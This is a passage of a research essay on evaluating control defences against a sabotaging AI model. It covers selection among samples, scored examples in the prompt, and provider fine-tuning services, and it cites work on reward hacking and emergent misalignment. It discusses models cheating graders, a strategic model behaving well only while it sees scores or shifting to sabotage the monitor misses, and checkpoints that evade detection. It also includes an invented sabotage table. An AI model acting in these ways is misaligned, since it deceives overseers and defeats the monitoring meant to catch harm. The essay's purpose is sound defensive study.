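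An evaluator with inference-only access can measure such a curve directly. Suppose it draws N outputs for each job, ranks them by monitor score and has experts judge their true quality. The output ranked i-th is the best of a random subset of n with probability

C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the expert judgements by these probabilities gives the expected quality of best-of-n for every n up to N, without any new samples. If quality improves with n, the monitor's score points in the right direction for this model's present outputs, and the evaluator can see where the improvement stops. The judgements have to be independent of the monitor, and sabotage that the experts also miss will not show up.

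### Selection compared with actual training

A score that works well for selection can still be a poor training signal. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same language model. The reward models' scores on a separate benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose. The researchers then trained the language model with PPO on 17 reward models. Those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similarly good results, but some of the top scorers helped little when they came from a different line of models than the one being trained. This matters for control because a monitor may well come from a different line than the untrusted model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) likewise finds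 that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its success during training.

Part of the reason is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards for the original model's answers to the same prompt. If all scores shrink towards their average by a factor of ten, best-of-n selects the same outputs, but V falls by a factor of 100 and the minimum training time rises about 4.6 times. Rescaling the scores would undo this, but the paper also shows that the same reward model may separate one language model's outputs well and another's badly.

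The rate of a behaviour before training also does not determine how fast training will change it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems whose graders had loopholes, and noted the step at which at least half of the model's answers exploited one. Models that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not always reach that step sooner. The same starting model could reach it at very different times if the researchers changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. Their simulator predicted the typical step for new training plans with an error of about 11 per cent, but they first had to fit it to ten real runs of a smaller model.

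Selecting among a model's samples may rarely turn up a behaviour that training later makes common. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights cheated, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of its answers before training, but learned to do so regularly during reinforcement learning. If that starting rate were the same on every problem, a set of 16 answers would include a cheating one only 1.4 per cent of the time, and an evaluator would need about 770 answers to have an even chance of seeing one. Models also differ in whether they learn such behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2 per cent of which showed cheating, and then applied reinforcement learning with a flawed grader. These few bad examples had a large effect on later training, but Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, unlike the other models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

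Training on carefully selected outputs can still have side effects that the outputs don't show. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used GPT-4o mini to generate coding answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any cheating that remained, which left 146 examples. They then trained models on these examples without the encouraging prompt. Cheating became more common in GPT-4o but less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often before the training. The final answers were honest, but the written reasoning before them mentioned test cases in half of the examples and stated an intention to pass the tests in about a third, so training may have reinforced that way of thinking. An evaluator who checked only the selected answers would have found no cheating and no sign of how training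 on them would affect each model.

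## Can examples in the prompt stand in for training?

Selecting among samples doesn't change what the model generates, but putting examples in the prompt does. A language model that reads a few solved problems often solves the next one in the same way, even though its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. An evaluator with inference-only access could show the untrusted model its own past work with the monitor's scores, and use the resulting change in behaviour to predict what training on those scores would do. In some simplified models, the prediction would be exact. In ordinary language models, examples and training have different effects, and one of the clearest differences is how far what the model learns generalises beyond the cases it learned from.

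### How the test works

The evaluator lets the model do a batch of jobs and has the monitor score them. The evaluator then puts k of these jobs, with their scores, at the top of a prompt, adds a new job, and has someone other than the monitor judge whether the model sabotages it. This is repeated with many new jobs and increasing values of k. Some of the new jobs should be of a kind missing from the examples. As a control, the evaluator also runs the test with the scores shuffled so that they no longer match the work.

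The following results are invented. The model again writes evaluation code, which the monitor can judge, and cleans data, which the monitor can't judge. All the examples in the prompt are evaluation code.

| Examples in the prompt | Sabotage in new evaluation code | Sabotage in data cleaning | Sabotage in new evaluation code, scores shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% | 19% |
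| 16 | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| 64 | 4% | 10% | 17% |

With shuffled scores, the rate falls by only 3 points, perhaps because the model imitates the mostly honest work in the prompt. The other 13 points depend on the scores. Converting each rate p to ln(p/(1 − p)), the parameter θ of the two-choice model, lets us compare the two kinds of work. This parameter falls by 1.79 for evaluation code and by 0.81 for data cleaning, so about 45 per cent of the improvement carries over to data cleaning.

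The effect of the examples carried over by about 45 per cent, but the effect of training on evaluation code could carry over by a very different amount. The earlier pair of models, one with shared parameters and one with separate parameters, would both produce this table, because their outputs are identical for every prompt, including prompts full of scored examples. Yet training would carry over completely in the model with shared parameters and not at all in the other. Examples in the prompt can therefore support only a statistical forecast, which is good if real models tend to respond to examples and to training in similar ways.

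### When attention reproduces a gradient step

The theoretical case for such a tendency starts from attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier in the text. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the other tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. Standard attention passes the matches through a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and add up to 1. Linear attention skips this step and uses the matches directly as weights.

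von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of linear attention can do exactly what one step of gradient descent does in linear regression. The regression model is ŷ = wx, and its loss over N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One gradient step with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

Suppose there are two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule y = 2x, and that w starts at 0 with η = 0.2. The step changes w by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for a new input of 3 then rises from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

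A linear attention layer can make the same prediction from the same examples. Its keys are the xᵢ, its values are the yᵢ, and its query is the new input. The layer multiplies each key by the query to get the matches, 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then multiplies each value by its match and adds the results, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Scaling this by η/N = 0.1 gives 3, the same prediction as the gradient step. The two calculations differ only in the order of multiplication. Gradient descent multiplies each yᵢ by xᵢ first and applies the total to the new input, while attention multiplies each xᵢ by the new input first. If w doesn't start at zero, the values have to be the errors yᵢ − wxᵢ.

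The layer in this example has weights chosen by hand, but von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear attention layers on many random regression tasks. A trained layer reached the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves this result for a single linear attention layer trained on linear regression.

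The result requires linear attention, inputs that each share a token with their answer, and training that consists of regression tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues relax the second condition by showing that deeper models can learn to combine inputs and answers in their early layers. They expect their account to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works. The gradient step updates a small regression model that exists only within the calculation, and nothing in this construction links that update to a change in the language model's own weights.

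### A prompt as a change of weights

*Learning without training* comes closer to the language model's own weights. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small neural network, whose first step is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that removing the examples from the prompt and changing W instead can produce exactly the same output. Let a be the attention output without the examples and δ the amount by which the examples change it. The smallest change to W that has the same effect is

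ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

We can check this by multiplying W + ΔW by a, which gives Wa + Wδ, the same output W produces when the examples are present. The change ΔW is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank 1, which is lower than the rank of most LoRA adapters.

The prompt corresponds to a different set of weights for each token, whereas training produces one set for all of them. To illustrate with invented single numbers in place of matrices, suppose W is 3 and the examples raise the attention output for one token from 2 to 4. The result, W times the attention output, rises from 6 to 12, and raising W to 6 would do the same without the examples. If the examples raise the attention output for another token from 5 to 6, the result rises from 15 to 18, and matching that without the examples requires a W of 3.6.

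The theorem needs almost no conditions beyond a nonzero a. It holds for any prompt, including one without examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained model. This generality limits what an evaluator can infer from it. A prompt's effect is always equivalent to some change of weights, but that change need not resemble the one that training on the same text would produce. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as a sequence of gradient steps, but they note that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way.

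In their experiments with a transformer trained on linear regression, the weight changes implied by the prompt pointed in much the same direction as the updates from actual fine-tuning on the same examples, and both lowered the test error at a similar rate. They also fitted a single weight change to the separate changes for up to 100 inputs. With enough inputs, it came close to reproducing the prompt's effect on new inputs. But this was a one-layer model doing regression, where one rule fits every input. A prompt that affects evaluation code and data cleaning differently would be harder to reproduce with a single weight change.

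### Scored examples and policy gradients

Regression examples come with correct answers, but a monitor supplies only scores. Kaneko and Baldwin study this case. The model sees several of its own outputs for one task, each with a score, and then produces another. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, construct a linear attention layer in which the match for each example equals its score. If h is the model's internal state, yᵢ a vector that represents the i-th output and rᵢ its score, the layer computes

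h ← h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ.

This moves the internal state towards high-scoring outputs. It is exactly the REINFORCE update for that state, though not for the weights, if the scores average zero and the final layer turns internal states into outputs in the simplest possible way. A layer with standard softmax attention instead weights each example in proportion to exp(rᵢ/τ), where τ is a constant. Soft best-of-n uses the same kind of weighting to choose among samples.

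The condition on the average matters for a monitor that gives only positive scores. Suppose an honest job scores 0.9 and a sabotaged one 0.2, and the vectors for different outputs don't overlap. With these raw scores, the layer favours the honest output but makes both more likely compared with everything else the model could write. Subtracting the average changes the scores to 0.35 and −0.35, so the layer makes the sabotaged output less likely. An evaluator who puts raw scores in the prompt can't assume that a real model subtracts the average.

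More examples also do something different from more training. The sum has a factor of 1/N, so each example counts for less as N grows. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that in their simplified model, the KL divergence from the original model is at most

½Λ(η r_max y_max)²,

where r_max is the largest score in absolute value, y_max is the length of the longest output vector, and Λ measures how strongly the output probabilities react to changes in h. N does not appear in this bound. Adding examples makes the average more reliable but doesn't let a single prompt move the model further, whereas each training step starts from where the previous one ended.

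Real models behave in a partly similar way. Kaneko and Baldwin tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, giving each model eight scored outputs at a time. On reading and mathematics benchmarks, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. The correlation fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the scores, so the models were using the scores and not just recognising good work. It was highest in the largest model and lowest in the smallest.

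They also fine-tuned copies of the models with one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs, and compared the changes in probability with those from the prompt. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.45 for every combination of model and task. This is the most direct evidence in favour of the substitute, since it involves scores, ordinary models and real training. A cosine of 0.45 is still modest, since only about a fifth of one change, measured by squared length, lies in the direction of the other. The comparison also covers only one training step and the eight outputs the model had just seen or trained on, so it doesn't test carry-over to new tasks. The prompt also ended with an instruction to produce an output with a higher score, which REINFORCE training does not include.

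### Evidence that ordinary models learn differently

Critics of the theory point out that a transformer's ability to carry out gradient descent doesn't mean that ordinary language models do so. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) note that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the theory's hand-built construction would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, but the actual matrices are far less sparse. The construction also sets one matrix to η/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt, and it is unclear how fixed weights would adjust to that number. In GPT-J, in-context learning stayed about equally good over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing, so it can't depend on one special set of weights.

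A simpler test is whether the order of the examples matters. It makes no difference to a gradient step on a whole batch, which averages over the examples, but it often matters in a prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples of classifying news articles in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied much more across orders than those of copies fine-tuned on the examples one at a time, even though order can affect that kind of training too. An evaluator who uses prompt examples in place of training should therefore average over several orders, or part of the measured effect may come from which job came last.

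They also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting also usually gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on eight examples, accuracy on four classification tasks was between 36 and 49 per cent. Reaching 65 to 75 per cent took 512 examples, more than would fit in the model's prompt.

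In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined the best-known evidence that ordinary models learn in context by gradient descent, which came from a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues. Dai and colleagues measured how prompt examples and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, and reported that the changes were similar. Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in the similarity measure. Because of the way it rescaled the outputs, two large, unrelated random changes could score 0.25 instead of zero.

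On a corrected measure of similarity, a trained model with 1.3 billion weights scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five classification tasks. A model with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high on four of the five. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on three tasks and slightly lower on the other two.

Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to expect learning from examples in the prompt to differ from training. When a model reads examples, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in training the gradient for each layer also depends on later layers. They tried a version of gradient descent that removes this dependence on later layers and trains each layer separately. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but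 both remained low.

These experiments used small, old models and tested whether prompt examples and training share a mechanism, which is more than the evaluator needs. Prompt examples can still give a useful forecast if they tend to change behaviour in the same ways as training. But given these results, the evaluator can't assume that they do.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* tests the reverse, whether training can stand in for a prompt. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B a text passage either in the prompt or as training data for a single gradient step. The model correctly answered 87.7 per cent of questions about the passage when it was in the prompt, and 47.3 per cent after the gradient step. On a second task, predicting how a text continues, the figures were 43.0 and 29.1 per cent. More steps might have narrowed these gaps, but the theory predicts a match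 for a single step.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model in advance so that a later gradient step would reproduce more of a prompt's effect. Accuracy after the step rose to 58.6 per cent on the questions and 37.2 per cent on the continuations, closing 28 and 58 per cent of the two gaps respectively. When they confined the gradient step to a low-rank adapter and prepared the adapter's starting weights in the same way, accuracy on the questions reached 72.0 per cent. A developer can therefore use earlier training to increase the resemblance between prompting and training. The resemblance may also differ from model to model, so an evaluator who finds a close match in one model has only limited reason to expect it in another.

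### How far the lesson spreads

For a training-based defence, whether the model applies a lesson to different jobs matters more than whether it repeats it on similar ones. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on this point. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either by fine-tuning it on them or by putting them in its prompt, and tested whether it could draw conclusions that the facts implied but did not state.

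One dataset described fictional celebrities in sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and the model then had to pick the right name given only the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers in the training data. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on sentences in the original order would have missed this failure.

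The prompt's advantage was smaller in other tests, though still noticeable when the model had to reverse comparisons between nonsense words. In a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts pointed to the same answer. When the model had learned only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest, the prompt hardly helped more than fine-tuning.

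If sabotage follows the same pattern, the 45 per cent carry-over in the invented table probably overestimates the carry-over from training. A model that reads low scores for hidden bugs in evaluation code can infer that hidden errors in data cleaning are unwelcome too, just as it can reverse a sentence in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the same cases may teach it only about evaluation code. But Lampinen and colleagues tested knowledge of facts, and a tendency to sabotage may carry over differently.

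The size of the error also depends on how the developer trains the model. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draw inferences from facts in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This greatly improved generalisation, in many cases beyond what the prompt alone achieved. A developer who expands each confirmed case of sabotage into many related ones before training might therefore get more carry-over than one who trains on the bare cases. Using examples in the prompt as a substitute for training would overestimate carry-over more for the developer who uses the bare cases, and might even underestimate it for the one who expands them.

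Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that GPT-4o showed after fine-tuning on insecure code, offers a closer comparison to sabotage. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied how this misbehaviour depends on a new prompt's similarity to the training data. They fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the training data. Another model then rated how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer was.

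The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answers were. The average rank correlation was −0.73 for the trained models, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is weaker for individual prompts than the first figure suggests, but the trend appeared in all 12 combinations. When they instead used a prompt to make a model adopt a harmful persona, its behaviour also changed, but they found no such trend with distance.

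A list of examples may act differently from a persona, which is an instruction. Afonin and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, have asked whether narrow bad examples in a prompt can also cause broad misbehaviour. If they can, the effect would look like emergent misalignment. To use it to forecast the effect of training, an evaluator would also need to know that misbehaviour from the prompt fades with distance from the examples at about the same rate as misbehaviour from training on them.

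Li and colleagues found that the format of the data also matters. They rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. On average, models fine-tuned on the rewritten data gave misaligned answers about half as often. An evaluator who condenses past jobs into a list of outputs and scores also changes their format, and this alone could weaken or strengthen the effect.

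### In which direction the estimate is wrong

Putting examples in the prompt differs from real training in four other ways. Researchers do not appear to have measured how much each one distorts the forecast, so the directions of error given here rest on reasoning and the indirect evidence above. An estimate is too favourable to the defence if it predicts less sabotage after training than would remain.

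#### The model can read the scores

In real training, the scores change the model's weights, but the model need not see them. When scored examples in the prompt replace training, the model can read the scores, and a capable model can infer that somebody is rewarding honest work and watching for sabotage. A strategic model could then behave well only while it sees the scores, which would make the defence look better than it is, or ignore them to make a useful defence look worthless. The model can also learn from the scores which kinds of sabotage the monitor misses. If it switches to those, the evaluator learns about the monitor's weaknesses, but training might not cause the same switch.

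The evaluator can reduce this problem by showing only work that the monitor approved, and leaving out the scores and any request for a higher score. This resembles supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs more than reinforcement learning. The model might still infer the purpose from the choice of examples, but the prompt contains fewer clues.

#### The effect ends with the prompt

Once the evaluator removes the examples, the model behaves exactly as before. The test therefore cannot show whether an improvement from training would survive later fine-tuning or whether the old behaviour would return, as some of the planted backdoors did. If the evaluator assumes that the improvement lasts, the estimate will be too favourable to the defence whenever the effect of real training would fade. The test also cannot detect lasting damage from training to the model's other skills, which again makes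 the defence look better than it is.

A developer could instead keep the examples in every prompt. The measurements would then apply to a defence the developer can use, which changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. This defence would require extra computation on every job, and it belongs in the comparison alongside filtering and redoing flagged work.

#### The prompt limits the amount of data

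Suppose a job takes up 5,000 tokens and the model accepts prompts of a million tokens, enough for about 200 jobs. If the model sabotages 2 per cent of them and the monitor from the two-choice example checks half, the prompt will contain on average four acts of sabotage, of which the monitor has flagged one or two, and about ten false flags. Online training could continue for thousands of jobs, so in this respect the estimate is too unfavourable. Filling the whole prompt may not help either. Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size because long prompts made the model perform worse.

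The error probably reverses when the developer trains on only a few cases. Shen and colleagues found that a model usually learned more from eight examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them. Results from the same prompt could therefore overstate the benefit of adversarial training on eight confirmed cases and understate the benefit of a year of online training.

#### Instructed behaviour may respond differently

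An evaluator who wants to test the defence against a saboteur, but cannot train one, has to instruct the model to sabotage. The scored examples then compete with that instruction. The model might give up sabotage after a few low scores because it was only playing a part, whereas a trained tendency would persist. The estimate of the defence would then be too favourable. The estimate would be too unfavourable if the model kept sabotaging because every new prompt repeats the instruction, while real training would gradually remove the tendency. Which error would be larger is unknown. The persona results of Li and colleagues suggest that a forecast based on instructions would show about the same change in distant situations as in similar ones, whereas training would mostly affect jobs similar to its data.

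To do without the instruction, the evaluator needs a model that somebody has trained to sabotage. If the evaluator can also train that model further, it can measure these errors by comparing the forecast from the prompt with the result of the training.

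## What can be tested through a provider's fine-tuning service?

A fine-tuning service lets a customer train a closed commercial model without holding its weights. The customer uploads examples or a grader, the provider runs the training, and the customer then sends prompts to the changed model. An evaluator can therefore update a model and measure how it responds, which prompting alone does not allow. But the provider controls most details of the training, the newest OpenAI model that outsiders can train dates from August 2025, and OpenAI is closing its service.

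### What goes in and what comes back

For supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads a file of prompts, each paired with the desired answer. According to Google Cloud's guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the file should contain at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer chooses a base model and can set the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate. When the job ends, the customer gets an address to which it can send prompts and, by default, checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

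For preference tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks which one it prefers. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, as Microsoft notes, needs no separate reward model. It minimises

−log σ(β [log(π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))]),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π₀ the model before training and σ the logistic function. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

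Reinforcement fine-tuning needs prompts and a grader, but no finished answers. In OpenAI's service, the customer writes the grader, uploads a training set and a validation set, starts the job, watches the scores and deploys the result. The service repeatedly samples answers, grades them and updates the model. OpenAI reproduces a log entry from a real job in which one of 20 steps took about 12 minutes. The token counts imply that the grader scored about 500 answers in that step, so the whole job would have involved roughly 10,000 answers.

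Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry, which has a similar training service. A grader there can compare text, run Python code or get a score from another language model, and customers can combine several graders in a formula. An evaluator can therefore build the reward R = T − λF with one grader for the task and another as the monitor. If the developer would check only half of all jobs, the evaluator can mark half of the prompts as unchecked and use a Python grader to ignore flags on those.

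### Which service suits which defence

Adversarial training on confirmed cases can be done with supervised or preference tuning. Suppose the untrusted model writes an evaluation script that silently skips part of the test data, and a reviewer confirms the fault and corrects it. A supervised example would contain the task and the corrected script, and a preference example would also include the faulty script. Preference tuning would suit a small bug in a long piece of otherwise good work, because everything before the altered line has the same probability in both scripts and cancels out of the DPO formula. Training then concentrates on the point where the scripts differ.

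In the two-choice model, with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, about 49 DPO steps on one such pair would lower the sabotage rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent, whereas online training took about 1,500 steps. As with replayed cases, this advantage depends on a single parameter controlling all sabotage.

To train online on a monitor's scores, the evaluator needs the provider's reinforcement fine-tuning service, with the monitor as grader. To update the model after an incident, the evaluator can submit a new job with examples written after the failure, or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Going back undoes only the evaluator's own training, and the evaluator can't restore the provider's older weights unless the provider still offers them as a separate snapshot.

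All of these tests need a model that sabotages often enough to measure. The evaluator could train the model to sabotage with one fine-tuning job and try to remove the behaviour with another, if the service lets a new job start from a tuned model. Microsoft announced in August 2025 that customers could copy a checkpoint and use the copy in a new fine-tuning job.

However, the plan may need two methods that the provider doesn't offer for the same model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum thread from May 2026, a customer complained that OpenAI offered supervised tuning only for variants of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. An evaluator using o4-mini could not plant sabotage with written examples, so it would have to use rewards both to plant the sabotage and to train it away. But reinforcement learning can't strengthen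 a behaviour that the model never produces. The evaluator could get the model to sabotage some of the time by instructing it to, but would then be training away obedience to that instruction.

### Online training in batches

A service trains on a fixed file, whereas a developer's online training continues alongside the model's work. The evaluator can approximate this with a series of jobs:

1. The current model does a batch of k tasks once each, as it would in deployment, and a judge independent of the monitor counts the sabotage.
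2. The evaluator submits the same prompts to the reinforcement service, with the monitor as grader.
3. The resulting model does the next k tasks, and the cycle repeats.

The counts from step 1 estimate the harm during training, and the change in the rate shows how quickly the model learns. But the model completes the whole first batch before any training. In the two-choice example, it commits about 17 bad acts while continuous training lowers the rate of bad acts from 20 to 0.2 per cent. With batches of 500, it commits 100 in the first batch alone. An evaluator who reported the batched count for a defence that updates after every job would greatly overstate the harm.

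Another error has the opposite effect, making the test understate harm. The reinforcement service samples new answers to the prompts instead of training on the work from step 1. If it samples eight answers per prompt, the model gets eight graded attempts for every job it does in deployment, and the extra attempts harm nobody. If a developer trained only on completed work, the model would improve more slowly per job and therefore do more harm. The evaluator could compensate by submitting only one prompt in eight.

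For supervised tuning, the evaluator can keep the deployment outputs that the monitor did not flag and train the model to imitate them. In the earlier invented example, the model sabotaged 20 per cent of its jobs, and 7.7 per cent of the outputs left after filtering were sabotaged. If the model learns to imitate those outputs exactly, it will sabotage the same share of the next batch.

The effect of further rounds depends on why the monitor missed those cases. If it misses 30 per cent of all sabotage at random, the second round lowers the rate to 2.7 per cent and the third to 0.9. But if it always misses the same kinds of sabotage and flags the same kinds of honest work, the first round removes everything it would flag, and the rate stays at 7.7 per cent in all later rounds. Repeated fine-tuning jobs on a real model could show which of these happens, but selecting among samples from the untrained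 model could not.

### Which models outsiders can still train

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable for closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, active customers will be unable to create jobs, but existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

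OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By mid-November, it no longer listed o4-mini among the models awaiting shutdown, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. The reinforcement service supported only o4-mini, so active customers were apparently left with supervised and preference tuning. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions are scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model tuned from either one just before the fine-tuning service closes would work for little more than a week.

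Microsoft has kept more of its fine-tuning service open. Microsoft (2026) announced on 30 May that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was moving from preview to "gated" general availability, meaning customers need approval. Its June 2026 documentation describes a stricter rule, with access by invitation only. An older copy of the same guide, still in circulation, lists GPT-5 as a private preview.

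Microsoft's June schedule lets existing customers continue training the older models o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o until at least April 2027, and use the fine-tuned versions until October 2027. New customers were to lose this option when the underlying models retired in October 2026. These dates can change. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, had put the earliest end of GPT-4o training at the end of September 2026.

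In December 2025, Google Cloud published limits for supervised tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. Its March 2026 instructions still used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their example. Google may have added newer models since.

Outsiders have had a harder time training Anthropic's models. In November 2024, Amazon opened supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, on its Bedrock cloud service. Amazon may still accept jobs for it, but the model is several generations old. Microsoft sells access to newer Claude models, but its June schedule for tuned models covers only OpenAI's.

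| Service | Newest tunable models known | Method | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | Supervised, preference | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Reinforcement | Customers with an invitation |
| Microsoft | o4-mini (April 2025) | Reinforcement | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
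| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family (April 2025) | Supervised, preference | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite (2025) | Supervised | Google Cloud customers |

A new evaluator can therefore test training on caught cases with Gemini, but needs an invitation from Microsoft to train a closed OpenAI model on a monitor's scores. Microsoft announced in late 2025 that it also hosts training for open-weight models such as Qwen3 32B, but an evaluator can train those without a provider's permission.

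### How the service's limits distort the result

#### Screening

Providers screen fine-tuning jobs because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. OpenAI screens training files automatically, then tests the finished model in 13 categories, including harassment and advice on illicit acts, and blocks it if too many answers fail. None of the categories covers bugs in research code, so many sabotage cases might pass. If the screening rejects the more serious cases, such as those involving computer security, the evaluator is left with a milder set and may underestimate how hard the behaviour is to remove.

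Blocked models can also bias the average. Suppose an evaluator runs the same defence ten times and the provider blocks two of the models because training had bad side effects. Averaging only the other eight would make the defence look safer than it was, so the evaluator should count the blocked runs as results.

#### The amount and length of the data

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service accepts at most 50,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, so the hypothetical deployment of 100,000 jobs would not fit in one training file. The test limit is a bigger problem when sabotage is rare, because 1,000 jobs may contain none. The evaluator can avoid this by running its own larger test on the finished model.

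Google accepts up to 10 million text examples, but each can be at most 131,072 tokens long. The record of a long research session may have to be split into several examples, which can hide bugs. For instance, a model might change a setting early in a session that doesn't affect an experiment until hours later. If the change and its effect end up in different examples, neither example shows why the change was wrong.

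#### The choice of monitor

A Python grader on Microsoft's service gets two minutes, one processor core, 2 gigabytes of memory and no network connection, so it can run a short test on code but can't repeat a long experiment. Model graders must come from a fixed list. Microsoft's guide names GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Microsoft (2026) added three versions of GPT-4.1 in April. Under the June schedule, the ordinary versions of all five were due to retire by mid-October, so the list may have changed again.

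A developer's real monitor might be a specially trained model or a team of reviewers with access to the whole project. If the evaluator has to use a weaker grader instead, training will probably look slower and less thorough than it would be with the real monitor. Microsoft describes a preview feature, the endpoint grader, that calls a program on another server. This would let the evaluator use almost any automatic monitor.

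#### Hidden training settings

Customers cannot see some of the training. Google lets them choose a multiplier for a recommended learning rate, but not the rate itself, and Microsoft chooses any setting that a customer leaves on automatic. OpenAI describes its method as a policy gradient, a term that covers many algorithms.

The provider might apply a hidden KL penalty, which could hold the sabotage rate at 2 per cent in the two-choice example. An evaluator who saw the rate level off there might conclude that the defence can't do better, but a developer could lower the rate further by removing the penalty. A longer training job would help distinguish the penalty's effect from slow learning, since the rate would keep falling if learning were slow.

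The choice of checkpoints can also mislead evaluators. OpenAI keeps the three with the highest average reward on the validation set. When the monitor is the grader, this favours the versions the monitor scores highest, including any that have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI lets customers pause a job to create a checkpoint at the current step, so an evaluator can instead choose in advance which steps to measure.

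#### Adapters and reasoning

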